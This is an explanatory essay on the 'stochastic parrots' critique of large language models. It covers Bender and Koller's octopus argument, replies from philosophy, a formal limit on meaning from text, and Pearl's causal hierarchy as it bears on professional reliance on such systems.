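# The stochastic parrots critique of large language models and what it means for high-stakes professional work

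## What the 2021 paper said and what people now mean by it

"Stochastic parrot" is a critical name for a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) coined it in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to describe a program that strings words together using statistics on how they combine, without regard to their meaning. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, as was her co-author Angelina McMillan-Major. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had led AI ethics research at Google, and Mitchell signed the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

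The phrase became much more widely known than the paper. By the time Bender, Costello and colleagues published an interview with Bender about it in *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025), the paper had more than 8,000 citations, and the American Dialect Society had picked "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. People now use the phrase to say that large language models do not understand anything, cannot work out what causes what, and make things up when a case is unusual. All of this matters to a lawyer or doctor deciding whether to rely on such a system, but these are separate claims, and only some come from the paper.

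### How developers make a language model, and how people use it

Bender and colleagues define a language model as a system trained to predict pieces of text from the text around them. These pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. Given the unfinished sentence "The defendant filed a motion to", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which might be 60% for "dismiss", 15% for "suppress" and close to zero for "was". Software then picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities. "Stochastic" refers to this random draw. The software adds the token to the sentence and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating the process a few hundred times to produce a page.

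The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion of them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text. At each position the model gives some probability *p* to the token that came next, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalty −log *p*. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one hundredth. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true, so a false sentence that thousands of people have written can easily come out as more probable than a true one that hardly anybody has written. However, the penalty also leaves open how the model arrives at its predictions, and a model that had to predict the last line of many worked calculations might do best by calculating.

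Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, or have people compare pairs of answers and adjust the model towards the ones they prefer, or reward answers that pass a program's check, such as a correct sum or code that passes a test. Because approval and correctness, as far as anyone measured them, have also shaped the finished assistant, it no longer purely predicts what people on the internet would write next.

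Many assistants also write out their working before they answer. Each line becomes part of the text used for the next prediction, so the model can build on intermediate results instead of producing the answer in one go. With retrieval, a search program finds relevant documents and gives the model passages from them along with the user's question. With tools, the model outputs a command, and the surrounding software carries it out (a calculation, a database query, a few lines of code) and returns the result as more text. A legal research product typically combines a language model with a search engine and a library of cases.

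A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated falsehood that a model produces. The 2021 paper contains an early example, though Bender and colleagues reprint it to make a point about coherence and do not discuss its accuracy. In a series of questions and answers about the Wagner group, the Russian mercenary company, GPT-3's answers named Dmitry Utkin as the group's leader and described him as a member of the Russian parliament since 2016 and an adviser, later deputy, to the head of Chechnya. Utkin had been an officer in military intelligence, as the answers also stated, but he never sat in parliament or held those posts in Chechnya. The true and false claims appear in the same even tone of an encyclopaedia entry, so a reader who did not already know Utkin's life could not tell them apart from the wording.

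Bender objects to the word "hallucination", though it remains in common use. In the interview with Costello and colleagues, she says the word suggests that the model perceives something, makes light of a symptom of mental illness, and implies that the system is mostly right and occasionally slips. In her view, the system does the same thing every time, which is to produce a likely next word. This last objection has some force, because a model can hallucinate without anything special going wrong.

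### What Bender, Gebru and their co-authors argued

Bender and her co-authors wrote the paper in the autumn of 2020, two years before ChatGPT. They had in mind BERT, a Google model that fills gaps in a text using the words on both sides, and GPT-3, which writes continuations. Most language models were then parts of other systems. A speech recogniser, for instance, would propose several transcripts of a recording, and a language model would rank them by how much they looked like ordinary text, while the information came from the person speaking. Bender recalls in the interview that the authors felt "kind of on thin ice" when they warned about machine-written text, because few people were yet using the models to write.

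The paper's subtitle is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", and size connects its arguments. BERT had 340 million parameters in 2019; Google's Switch-C, in early 2021, had 1.57 trillion. Bender and colleagues begin with the environmental harm of this growth. They cite an estimate that training one translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That figure includes an automated search through many possible designs, so it is a poor guide to an ordinary training run. They also report that training a basic BERT once takes about as much energy as a flight across America. Their moral point does not depend on the exact number. They argue that the people most exposed to climate change are often those for whom nobody builds language technology, and they ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives to suffer the climate effects of ever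 larger English models when nobody makes comparable ones for Dhivehi.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also shows how each step of collecting web text, even in very large amounts, makes it less representative of humanity. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, by following links from the discussion site Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. The makers of another collection threw out every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex. This removes pornography, but also places where gay and transgender people write about their own lives. Models trained on such text pick up its prejudices. In one study the paper cites, BERT linked phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Nobody can trace such a fault to its origin if nobody recorded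 what went into the data. The paper calls this lack of records "documentation debt" and recommends collecting only as much text as a project has the budget to document.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that the field was misjudging its own progress. Models were doing well on one test of language understanding after another, and researchers were putting great effort into getting more such results. But when other researchers removed telltale surface cues from the test questions, the scores fell. Such a cue is now usually called a shortcut, meaning a pattern that yields the right answer without the skill the test is meant to measure. This criticism drew on a more theoretical claim. Bender and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020, using a thought experiment about an octopus, that a system given only the form of language has no way to learn meaning.

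The passage that introduces the parrot is as much about readers as about machines. Bender and colleagues argue that when people talk, they rely on common ground, have something they want to convey, and keep a rough picture of what is in the other's mind. People bring the same habits to reading a stranger's writing. But a language model's text, Bender and colleagues argue, has no such intention behind it, nor any model of the world or of the reader's mind, so the reader supplies the meaning. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning".

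"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and gives an example from machine translation. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. The software translated it as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. Someone had taken a fluent translation for the man's own words. According to the paper, readers of longer and smoother passages would have even fewer clues that something was wrong. The paper returns repeatedly to accountability. A footnote proposes telling real communicative intent from text that software has merely steered towards a topic or style by asking whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of the output. Professions in which a named person signs the work already have a partial answer to that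 question, because that person is accountable for it.

Google objected to the paper, and Bender, Costello and colleagues cite press reports that its alarm led it to fire Gebru and Mitchell.

Other people later attached claims about causal reasoning and rare facts to the phrase "stochastic parrots." The 2021 paper has no argument about cause and effect, and it doesn't discuss why a model should do worse on a fact that appears once in its training data than on one that appears ten thousand times. The closest it comes is a footnote recommending that researchers look at a system's worst performance as well as its average and best.

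### A description, an argument and an insult

Bender regards the phrase as a description, not a theory. She told Costello and colleagues in October 2024 that saying a language model has no inner life does not insult the model, "because it's just a description". The image comes more from the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, than from the bird, and "stochastic" was added because the repetition is not word for word. In a May 2026 update she went further, saying that the phrase is neither an argument nor a testable hypothesis and that her target is what people do with the models. In keeping with this, Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, advise writers to describe systems by what people build them or use them to do, and to assign agency to the users and never to the software.

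This is a reasonable account of the 2021 passage, but Bender has since gone further. In a November 2024 lecture, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she told students that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking it a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy. The remark is fair if it means that pretraining rewards likely text whether or not it is true, although post-training on checked answers does aim at correctness. If it means that a model is right about as often as the toy, it is a claim about error rates, which anyone can test by counting. That claim is false, since current models solve problems in research mathematics.

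Critics of the phrase "stochastic parrots" tend to treat it as an argument. The blogger segyges, in *polly wants a better argument*, traces it to Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions of the people who use them. segyges also argues that governments already use language models for surveillance, that the models are good enough for the job, and that insisting they cannot work makes it harder to stop that use. It is odd that Bender's critics can make this practical complaint, since she too wants people to look at what institutions do with the technology.

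In a 2026 post, Mitchell instead distinguished language models from AI systems. She wrote that the phrase "stochastic parrots" fits language models, which learn to continue text, but not the systems that companies build. She still finds the phrase useful because people who see humanlike output are quick to assume that a humanlike mechanism produced it.

The distinction changes less than one might hope, according to the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio, who went through the defining passage line by line. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, grants that a model connected to a timetable can report whether a train has left, but argues that nothing has changed at the level of meaning, because the model receives the state of the train as text and responds with more text. That may be right, but a person on the platform needs a correct departure time, and a system that looks it up is more likely to give one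 than a system that guesses. Salvaggio has more trouble with the claim that a model's text is not shaped by any picture of the reader, since the industry now tunes its models, partly through human ratings, to suit a reader it imagines.

### One name, many claims

People now use "stochastic parrot" to mean at least seven different claims. The crudest is that a language model is a big table of which word tends to follow the last few. That was true of the n-gram models of earlier decades, which typically predicted a word from the five before it or fewer, but not of the models in the 2021 paper, and Bender and colleagues did not confuse the two. Other people mean that a model does not reason, even when its answer is right, or that its skill is a surface effect of training and will collapse when the cases change. Some argue that a model cannot revise a belief because its parameters stay fixed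 once training ends, although it can plainly use new information that a user gives it. Others mean that a model cannot take responsibility for what it says, that it has no goals of its own, or that it is not conscious.

Each of these claims has to be judged separately. Researchers can test for brittleness by changing the cases and checking whether the score changes. No experiment will settle whether a model can be party to a promise, because that depends partly on whom a society chooses to hold to their word. A spotless record in court would not answer the objection that a model is not conscious, and that objection would not help a client who wants to know how often the model's citations are wrong. Lumping the claims together lets a critic who has lost on one of them move to another, often without noticing. It also lets enthusiasts refute the claim that a model is a table of words and consider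 the matter closed. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, see a similar split between people who use the metaphor to dismiss the models and people who take every gain in capability as a reason to soften the criticism. They argue that both groups neglect to ask in what sense the models work and who bears the burden.

For someone who has to decide whether to hand over consequential work, four claims matter most:

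1. Language models have no grasp of meaning, because text alone gives them no access to what the text is about. This one is in the paper.
2. They cannot reason about causes. They pick up what tends to go with what, but they cannot work out what would happen if somebody acted, or what would have happened otherwise. People who argue this often add that learning about causes takes experiments, which a fixed body of text does not allow.
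3. They fail in rare cases. A model that handles common questions well will go wrong, often by hallucinating, on facts and situations that its training data barely covers. A later theorem gives this claim a mathematical footing that it did not have in 2021.
4. Their fluency misleads readers, who take well-formed text for the word of somebody who knows the subject and answers for it, and who therefore check too little. This is the paper's own main warning, and it could hold even if the other three turned out to be wrong.

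## Can a system trained only on text grasp meaning?

The claim that a language model cannot learn what text is about from text alone predates the stochastic parrots paper. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". If they are right, we can know this without testing any model, and neither more text nor a bigger model can change it.

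### The argument and the octopus

Bender and Koller define form as anything about language that an observer can record, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, written as a set *M* of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is the communicative intent, or what a speaker uses the expression to convey. Understanding an expression means working back from *e* to *i*. Words also have a conventional meaning, which stays constant across uses. Conventional meaning also relates to something outside language, because people must be able to check it against some model of the world. That world need not be physical and can include things like bank accounts.

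A language model's training text contains only expressions, not the intents behind them or the states of affairs that would make them true. Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of such text gives a model enough signal to learn how expressions relate to either. This follows only if text that lacks those intents and states of affairs also lacks usable evidence about them, and most of the later dispute is about that assumption.

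Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and type messages to each other over an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

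The octopus handles small talk well, since a reply to a remark about the evening only has to sound right. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has noticed that "coconut" and "rope" appear in sentences like those containing "mango" and "nail", and that B used to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she reads an opinion into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. To give a useful answer, the octopus would have to connect words with real sticks and bears, which it cannot do. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and one of its continuations advised punching the bear with a stick and running to the store.

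Many readers treated the story as a test and argued about whether the octopus could pass. Bender replied that the story is meant to show what the octopus's input lacks, whether or not the octopus fools anybody. Language researcher Julian Michael reviews the argument and records her reply in his 2020 essay *To Dissect an Octopus*. The paper uses a second example for the same purpose, in which a model is trained on every valid Java program on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but has no way to run them, and is then asked to execute one. Colleagues pointed out that real code comes with unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a model could learn some meaning from these tests if its developer had equipped it to recognise them.

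That is a large concession, because ordinary writing is full of passages that work like unit tests. A case report gives the treatment and then the outcome, and a textbook prints the answers at the back. Researchers would have to study models to find out whether a model needs special equipment to learn from these passages.

### Three plus five

In an appendix, Bender and Koller had GPT-2 continue the words "Three plus five equals". In five attempts it produced seven, six, ten, five and a line of dialogue with no number in it. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". Within the year the blogger Gwern Branwen tried their prompts on GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right and, after some rewording, gave passable advice in response to the prompt about a bear attack. GPT-3 was then a base model, the kind of system they meant by a "pure LM", so their prediction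 was wrong.

*To Dissect an Octopus* adds that GPT-2's mistakes were never good evidence that a system trained only on text can't grasp meaning. GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, and a character in a story who says "three plus five equals" may be about to make a joke. People also mention black sheep disproportionately often, because they rarely bother to say that a sheep is white. A model that predicts such text well will therefore sometimes produce falsehoods.

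Michael also notices how little the thesis predicts. Under the thesis, a system trained on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", but it doesn't specify which one, so a model that passes arithmetic tests doesn't disprove it. This makes the thesis hard to refute and of little use to someone deciding which tasks to give a model.

### Replies from philosophy and psychology

Researchers have not settled this question. In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, cited in the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half thought that a model trained only on text could gain some real understanding of language.

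Some opponents of the stochastic parrots critique reject its definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that "justice" refers to no physical object, and that anyone can understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. A postage stamp could be made of glass, and people would still recognise it as a stamp if they paid for it and attached it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies mostly in its links with concepts such as "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and text contains many such links.

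Bender and Koller had answered an early form of this argument. They grant that models learn which words are similar and how sentences fit together, but call the result a "potentially useful, but incomplete, reflection" of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill agree that it is incomplete. They treat the ability to pick out a coconut as one part of the concept, and think the octopus may have many of the other parts. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much of a concept a system needs before the word "meaning" applies. In law, many terms are defined largely by their role in legal reasoning. Nobody can point at an estoppel, and a student learns the term from what courts do with it. The word "rash", by contrast, refers to something a clinician can see.

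However, conceptual role traditionally includes drawing the right inferences from a word, as the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). Defenders of the models can overlook this condition. A model that places "estoppel" near the right words but draws the wrong consequences from it would not meet the theory's own standard.

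Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that never having met Peano or tasted an apple does not stop a language model's words from referring to them. If ants crawling in the sand happened to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", they would not have said anything. But if Luke, a student who has seen Peano's name only in that sentence, texts it to a friend, he says something about Peano, even though it is false (Gödel proved it) and Luke could not tell the two men apart. Luke's word refers to Peano because of its history, a chain of speakers going back to people who knew him. A language model's training text has the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the community of speakers in the way Luke does.

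Both claims could be true, because Bender and Koller's is about what a model can learn and Mandelkern and Linzen's is about what its words are connected to. The example also shows how little reference helps a user, since Luke successfully refers to Peano but is wrong about him.

A third reply grants that meaning involves the world and holds that text carries evidence about it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this with working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which is possible because gravity produced the movements. Human thought produced the text, so a learner may be able to recover some of its structure. They cite work in which a model trained only on text had arranged colour words much as people arrange colours. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) uses similar findings against the octopus: researchers can map the vectors that text models assign to words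 onto those that vision models assign to pictures, and so retrieve the right picture for a word. (The evidence from inside the models gets a section of its own.)

Bender answers with a second thought experiment in *ChatGP-why* (2023), a set of lecture slides. She puts the reader in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and Thai food, but no company, no pictures and no text in any other language, and asks whether they could learn Thai. The reader might search for a translation of a book they already know well, but Bender says that would bring in information from outside.

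She is right about that, but the example also helps her opponents. You would presumably recognise the book by its pattern, such as the way names recur and chapters follow each other. The Thai text would already contain most of the structure, and one familiar book might help you understand a large part of the library. That fits a result Piantadosi and Hill report, in which text-trained models needed only a few examples tied to the world to match the rest to it. Text alone may not connect a model's words to the world, but it may provide most of what the model needs once a few words are connected.

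### A ceiling on what words convey

There is also a mathematical version of Bender's side of the argument. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, treat the meaning *M* that a speaker intends, the utterance *U* and the context *C* as random quantities. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains once a listener has the words is H(*M* | *U*), and it splits into two parts:

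H(*M* | *U*) = H(*M* | *U*, *C*) + I(*M*; *C* | *U*)

H(*M* | *U*, *C*) is the doubt that remains even for a listener who is on the spot, and it is usually small. I(*M*; *C* | *U*) is what the situation would add to the words. If there are *k* possible meanings, and *p* is the probability of recovering the right one from the words alone, then

*p* ≤ 1 − (H(*M* | *U*) − H₂(*p*)) / log(*k* − 1)

where H₂(*p*) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*, at most one bit. The amount of training does not appear in the formula, so no amount of it raises the ceiling.

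Cheng and Cotterell tried this on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Chinese speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, and a fifth of the lines omitted one. With twelve possible pronouns, the ceiling on accuracy was about 93%, corresponding to about 0.6 bits of remaining uncertainty per line. A simple rule, using the pronoun if it was present and guessing "I" otherwise, was right 85% of the time. Language models of up to 14 billion parameters hardly improved on that.

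This limit is real, but it applies to people as well. The models saw one subtitle at a time, without the scene or the lines before it, and a Chinese speaker in that position would face the same limit. In practice, a user can supply part of the missing context by including the earlier conversation. For professional work, the theorem implies that nobody can reliably recover information that never got into a file. If a doctor saw that a patient looked grey and did not write it down, a model working from the notes is no better placed to know this than a colleague reading them.

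### Images, ratings and tools

Bender and Koller allowed from the start that a model could learn meaning from data that ties words to something else, to the extent that those data represent what speakers intend. Photographs with captions might provide that tie, but photographs with no link to the text would not. They also said that their argument did not apply to models given further training on, for example, reading questions with marked answers, because the marks add information beyond the form.

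Post-training supplies this kind of information. Cheng and Cotterell describe human ratings as a signal about communicative success that raw text does not contain. When a rater marks an answer down because it missed the point of the question, the model's training now includes some evidence about what the question was for. Raters can reward only what they notice, so their ratings are better evidence of what satisfied a reader than of what was true. Tools go further than ratings, because a model that runs a Java program and gets the result back has the information that was missing in the Java example.

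So the 2020 argument, as stated, covers base models and leaves open what today's assistants can learn. Bender has not narrowed her claim. In a 2025 passage that *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) quotes, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna still describe the models as manipulating form "with neither understanding nor communicative intent". She is equally unimpressed by retrieval. According to The Student Life, she told her audience in November 2024 that papier-mâché made of good data is still papier-mâché. The image fits how the software assembles an answer, but a reader who receives a correct statute may not mind how the software produced it.

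### Whether somebody has to mean it

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that even if a model did connect the word "bat" with bats, it could not mean anything by the word. In their example, a woman called Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone around her would naturally hear a true remark about a cricket bat, but what she said was false, because she meant the animal. Her intention settled which claim she made. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has no such intentions, so there is no fact about which kind of bat its sentence concerns. On their view, readers supply a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the sentence.

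Part of their case relies on a doubtful account of how language models work. They write that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment. That is true only of the initial vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer then adjusts the vector using the surrounding words, so "bat" ends up with different vectors in a cricket report and a survey of caves. This does not prove that the model intends anything, but it removes one reason for saying that nothing in the model could distinguish the two meanings.

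Mandelkern and Linzen observe that small children refer to things without any thoughts about language or their community of speakers, so meaning cannot require very sophisticated intentions. Piantadosi and Hill go further and argue that a model's words have semantic intent whenever they arise from internal states with the right conceptual roles. No agreed test exists for such a minimal intention, and the dispute may remain unresolved for a long time.

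Bender ties intent to accountability, as the 2021 paper did, and in her 2023 slides she asks that a person or organisation clearly answer for any machine-written text. But people and organisations often have one without the other. A four-year-old means what she says, but nobody can hold her to a contract. A railway company answers for its departure boards, even when a computer displays a line that no employee specifically intended. A law firm or a hospital can therefore decide who answers for a document without first deciding whether the software meant it.

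### From "no understanding" to "unreliable"

In a November 2024 lecture, Bender said that correct output is correct "just by chance". This would follow from the octopus argument only with an extra premise, which Bender and Koller provide. They write that people keep finding new things to say, so a system that doesn't grasp meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. Since it cannot, they argue, it will eventually make a mistake.

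A system can answer new questions correctly without understanding them and without an infinite memory. A pocket calculator does not understand numbers and stores no list of sums, yet it can correctly add numbers that nobody has added before, because its circuits carry out a procedure that works for any sum that fits on its display. Whether training on text produces such procedures, and for which tasks, depends on the model.

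A mercury thermometer doesn't understand heat or even calculate anything. It is reliable because mercury expands as it warms, and it stops working below about −39°C, where mercury freezes. Nobody could discover that limit just by considering that the thermometer doesn't understand heat. They would have to know how it works or test it in extreme cold.

Lawyers and doctors ought to worry that a language model may resemble a pupil who has memorized the multiplication table up to twelve without understanding multiplication. The pupil answers every question from the table correctly but can only guess at 13 times 17, and may show no sign of guessing. If nine in ten exam questions come from the table, the pupil scores at least 90% overall, which doesn't reflect performance on either kind of question. The lack of understanding matters because the pupil has no way to work out answers that aren't in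 the table, but an examiner would discover this by asking a question from outside it, such as 13 times 17.

An answer is correct by chance if it would have been the same whatever the truth was. A stopped clock is right by chance twice a day. A working clock understands time no better, but its reading depends on the time. Similarly, a model that gives Paris as the capital of France is not right by chance, because if the capital were Lyon, people would have written Lyon, and training on their text would have made "Lyon" the likely answer. The model's answer depends on the fact through the people who knew it and wrote it down. That link fails where hardly anybody wrote the fact down, where many people wrote the same mistake, or where the world has changed since the training text was collected. In those cases Bender's phrase "stochastic parrot" is much closer to the truth, though retrieval can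 fix some of them by fetching a document from somebody who does know.

Bender and Koller themselves came close to separating understanding from performance. They considered models that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no matched sentences. If these models ever became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added that accurate translation may not require understanding. If it doesn't, a model's lack of understanding is no reason to expect poor translations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who take a very severe view of the models, also accept that a model can be useful without understanding. They hold that a model's sentence about bats is meaningless, but that a user who asked whether any mammals can fly may still gain knowledge from it.

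Bender's case against using chatbots for information rests on more than error rates. In the lecture slides *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, Bender (2024) calls a system that is correct 95% of the time "arguably more dangerous" than one that is correct half the time. This could easily be true, depending on how people behave, which researchers can study. If users check all of the worse system's answers and catch every error, none get through. If they trust the better system and check only a tenth of its answers, four or five of the five errors in every hundred answers get through. She adds that even a searchbot that was always right would be a bad way to get information, because people refine their questions and learn what to trust by seeing each source in context. This second objection has more force for a student writing a first legal memo than for a nurse converting milligrams.

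The octopus story gives professionals a reason to distrust fluent, relevant answers as evidence of competence. When a person explains estoppel clearly and relevantly, it is a fairly good sign that they have studied it and will get the next question right too. The octopus's messages were also relevant and well formed, but A could not tell from them how it would do with the bear. The story also suggests looking for errors in situations that are new or that depend on something nobody wrote down. It cannot provide an error rate or show whether a particular model fails in those situations more often than a tired colleague would. Finding that out requires testing both on the same cases and counting their errors.

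## What mathematics says about learning causes from text

The computer scientist Judea Pearl is the source of the strict form of the claim that a language model cannot learn causes from text. His theory separates three kinds of causal question and limits what data of one kind can reveal about another. These limits are theorems that apply to human researchers as much as to machines, but it is much less clear that they apply to a system that learns from text.

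### Seeing, doing and imagining

The lowest of Pearl's levels is association, or what goes with what. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among the cases where we observe X, such as the share of people with a certain cough who have pneumonia. The next level is intervention, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if somebody makes X happen. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example of a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. The shop cannot work this out from sales records alone, because customers will react to the change, and past prices may have been high for reasons that also affected sales, such as a shortage. The top level is the counterfactual, or what would have happened otherwise. "Was it the aspirin that cured my headache?" is a counterfactual question, whereas "Will aspirin cure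 my headache?" is about an intervention.

An invented hospital shows how far seeing and doing can come apart. It has records of 2,000 patients, half of whom took a drug:

| Recorded severity | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not take it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 400 (50%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Mild | 200 | 180 (90%) | 800 | 640 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 580 (58%) | 1,000 | 720 (72%) |

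Overall, patients who took the drug did worse than those who didn't, but they did better within both the severe and the mild group. Whether the hospital should use the drug depends on how these numbers came about.

Suppose doctors gave the drug mostly to patients who were already severely ill. Severity is then a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause (the drug) and the supposed effect (recovery). To find out what would happen if everyone took the drug, we take the recovery rate at each severity *z* and weight it by how common that severity is among all patients:

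P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, *z*) P(*z*)

Half the patients are severe, so this gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70% with the drug and 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60% without it. The drug therefore helps, if nothing else confounds the comparison. The raw 58% is lower than 70% because 80% of the people who took the drug were severely ill to begin with.

Now suppose that the patients all started out alike, the hospital assigned the drug by tossing a coin, and a nurse recorded severity a week later. The disease became severe in 80% of the people who took the drug and 20% of the rest. The drug caused this change in severity, so its true effect is the full difference between 58% and 72%, and comparing only patients of equal severity would hide the harm.

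The same table fits both a drug that raises recovery by ten percentage points and one that lowers it by fourteen. Data from two million patients in the same proportions would not help us choose between them. One sentence in the hospital's protocol, stating that doctors graded severity on admission, before treatment, would rule out the possibility that the drug is harmful.

Pearl and his colleagues describe such situations with structural causal models. A structural causal model has background variables *U* with their probabilities, a set of variables we are interested in, and for each of these a function that computes its value from the others. With severity Z, drug X and recovery Y, the hospital where severity decides treatment looks like this:

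Z ← f(*U*₁), X ← g(Z, *U*₂), Y ← h(X, Z, *U*₃)

where *U*₁, *U*₂ and *U*₃ are independent of each other. To compute the effect of do(X = 1), we delete the rule for X, write X ← 1 in its place and leave the other rules alone. This cuts the link from severity to treatment. Where the hospital tosses a coin, X depends on nothing but the coin, so there is no link to cut, and seeing and doing give the same answer.

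To answer a counterfactual question about one patient, we keep his background variables fixed and run the model twice, with and without the drug. Even a perfect experiment may not tell us what would have happened to him. Suppose a trial in patients with mild illness finds that 90% recover with the drug and 80% without it. One patient took the drug, did not recover, and sues. The drug might rescue ten patients in every hundred and harm nobody, in which case he would have stayed ill without it too. Or it might rescue twenty and prevent ten others from recovering, in which case he would have recovered without it. Both possibilities fit the trial results, so the probability that the drug prevented his recovery could be anything from 0 to 100%.

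### The causal hierarchy theorem

The problem in the invented hospital is typical. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020), Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, showing that data from one level almost never settle all the questions at a higher level. "Almost never" means that if we drew a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that a lower level would settle everything at a higher one would be zero. Between seeing and doing there are no exceptions, because for every causal model there is another that produces exactly the same observations but in which some action has a different effect.

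Their own medical example misleads in the opposite direction from the invented hospital, making a harmful drug look helpful. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to a disease, and only resistant people develop high blood pressure, which doctors treat with a drug. About 74% of the people who take the drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. But only 25% of the population would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did. It looks helpful because the people who get it are mostly those who could survive anyway.

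Bareinboim and colleagues warn against taking the theorem as a general impossibility result. Observations can reveal causes if we add assumptions. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) give the example that observations alone are enough to recover the whole model if every relationship is linear, the noise does not follow a bell curve, and no hidden factor affects two variables at once. But they also prove a version of the hierarchy theorem which implies that no statistical test can verify an assumption strong enough to make this possible in general. The assumption has to come from somewhere else, which might be physics, an experiment, or a nurse who remembers when she filled in the form.

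Recent work suggests that the missing information can be large and that this matters in practice. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which a short description of fixed length covers everything observation could reveal, but describing the effects of interventions takes a number of bits that grows with the square of the system's size. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) finds a related limit in electronic health records, which reflect both a patient's physiology and how the hospital cares for patients. Records from several hospitals may not be enough to determine how a patient's true condition affects the outcome at each one, or therefore whether the same biological mechanism is at work in all of them.

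Pearl wrote that a machine learning system which optimises some property of observed data, with no reference to the world outside the data, is "back to level-1", and that a better objective would not change this. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes the passage. Applied to language models, his claim would mean that no amount of training on next-word prediction could get them beyond association.

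### Text that already states the causes

Pearl changed his mind about part of this after trying ChatGPT. When Mackenzie (2023) asked him in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* whether AI programs were still limited to the lowest level, he answered that the restrictions no longer held, because "text may contain information on levels two and three". He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by a firing squad of two riflemen would have lived if one of them had held his fire. After some prompting, it answered that the other rifleman's shot would still have killed him, and Pearl gave the answer an A+.

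The theorem still holds, because it concerns data from the system we are asking about. A medical journal contains reports from people who ran trials, not a sample of patients. A sentence such as "we assigned the drug at random, and 70% recovered against 60%" is written knowledge about an intervention.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, worked this out formally and called it a "loop hole" in the theorem. They compare two ways of learning that altitude affects temperature. One is to infer the relationship from readings in many cities and mountains, using suitable assumptions. The other, which is something like what a language model does, is to look it up in Wikipedia, where somebody has already written down the result.

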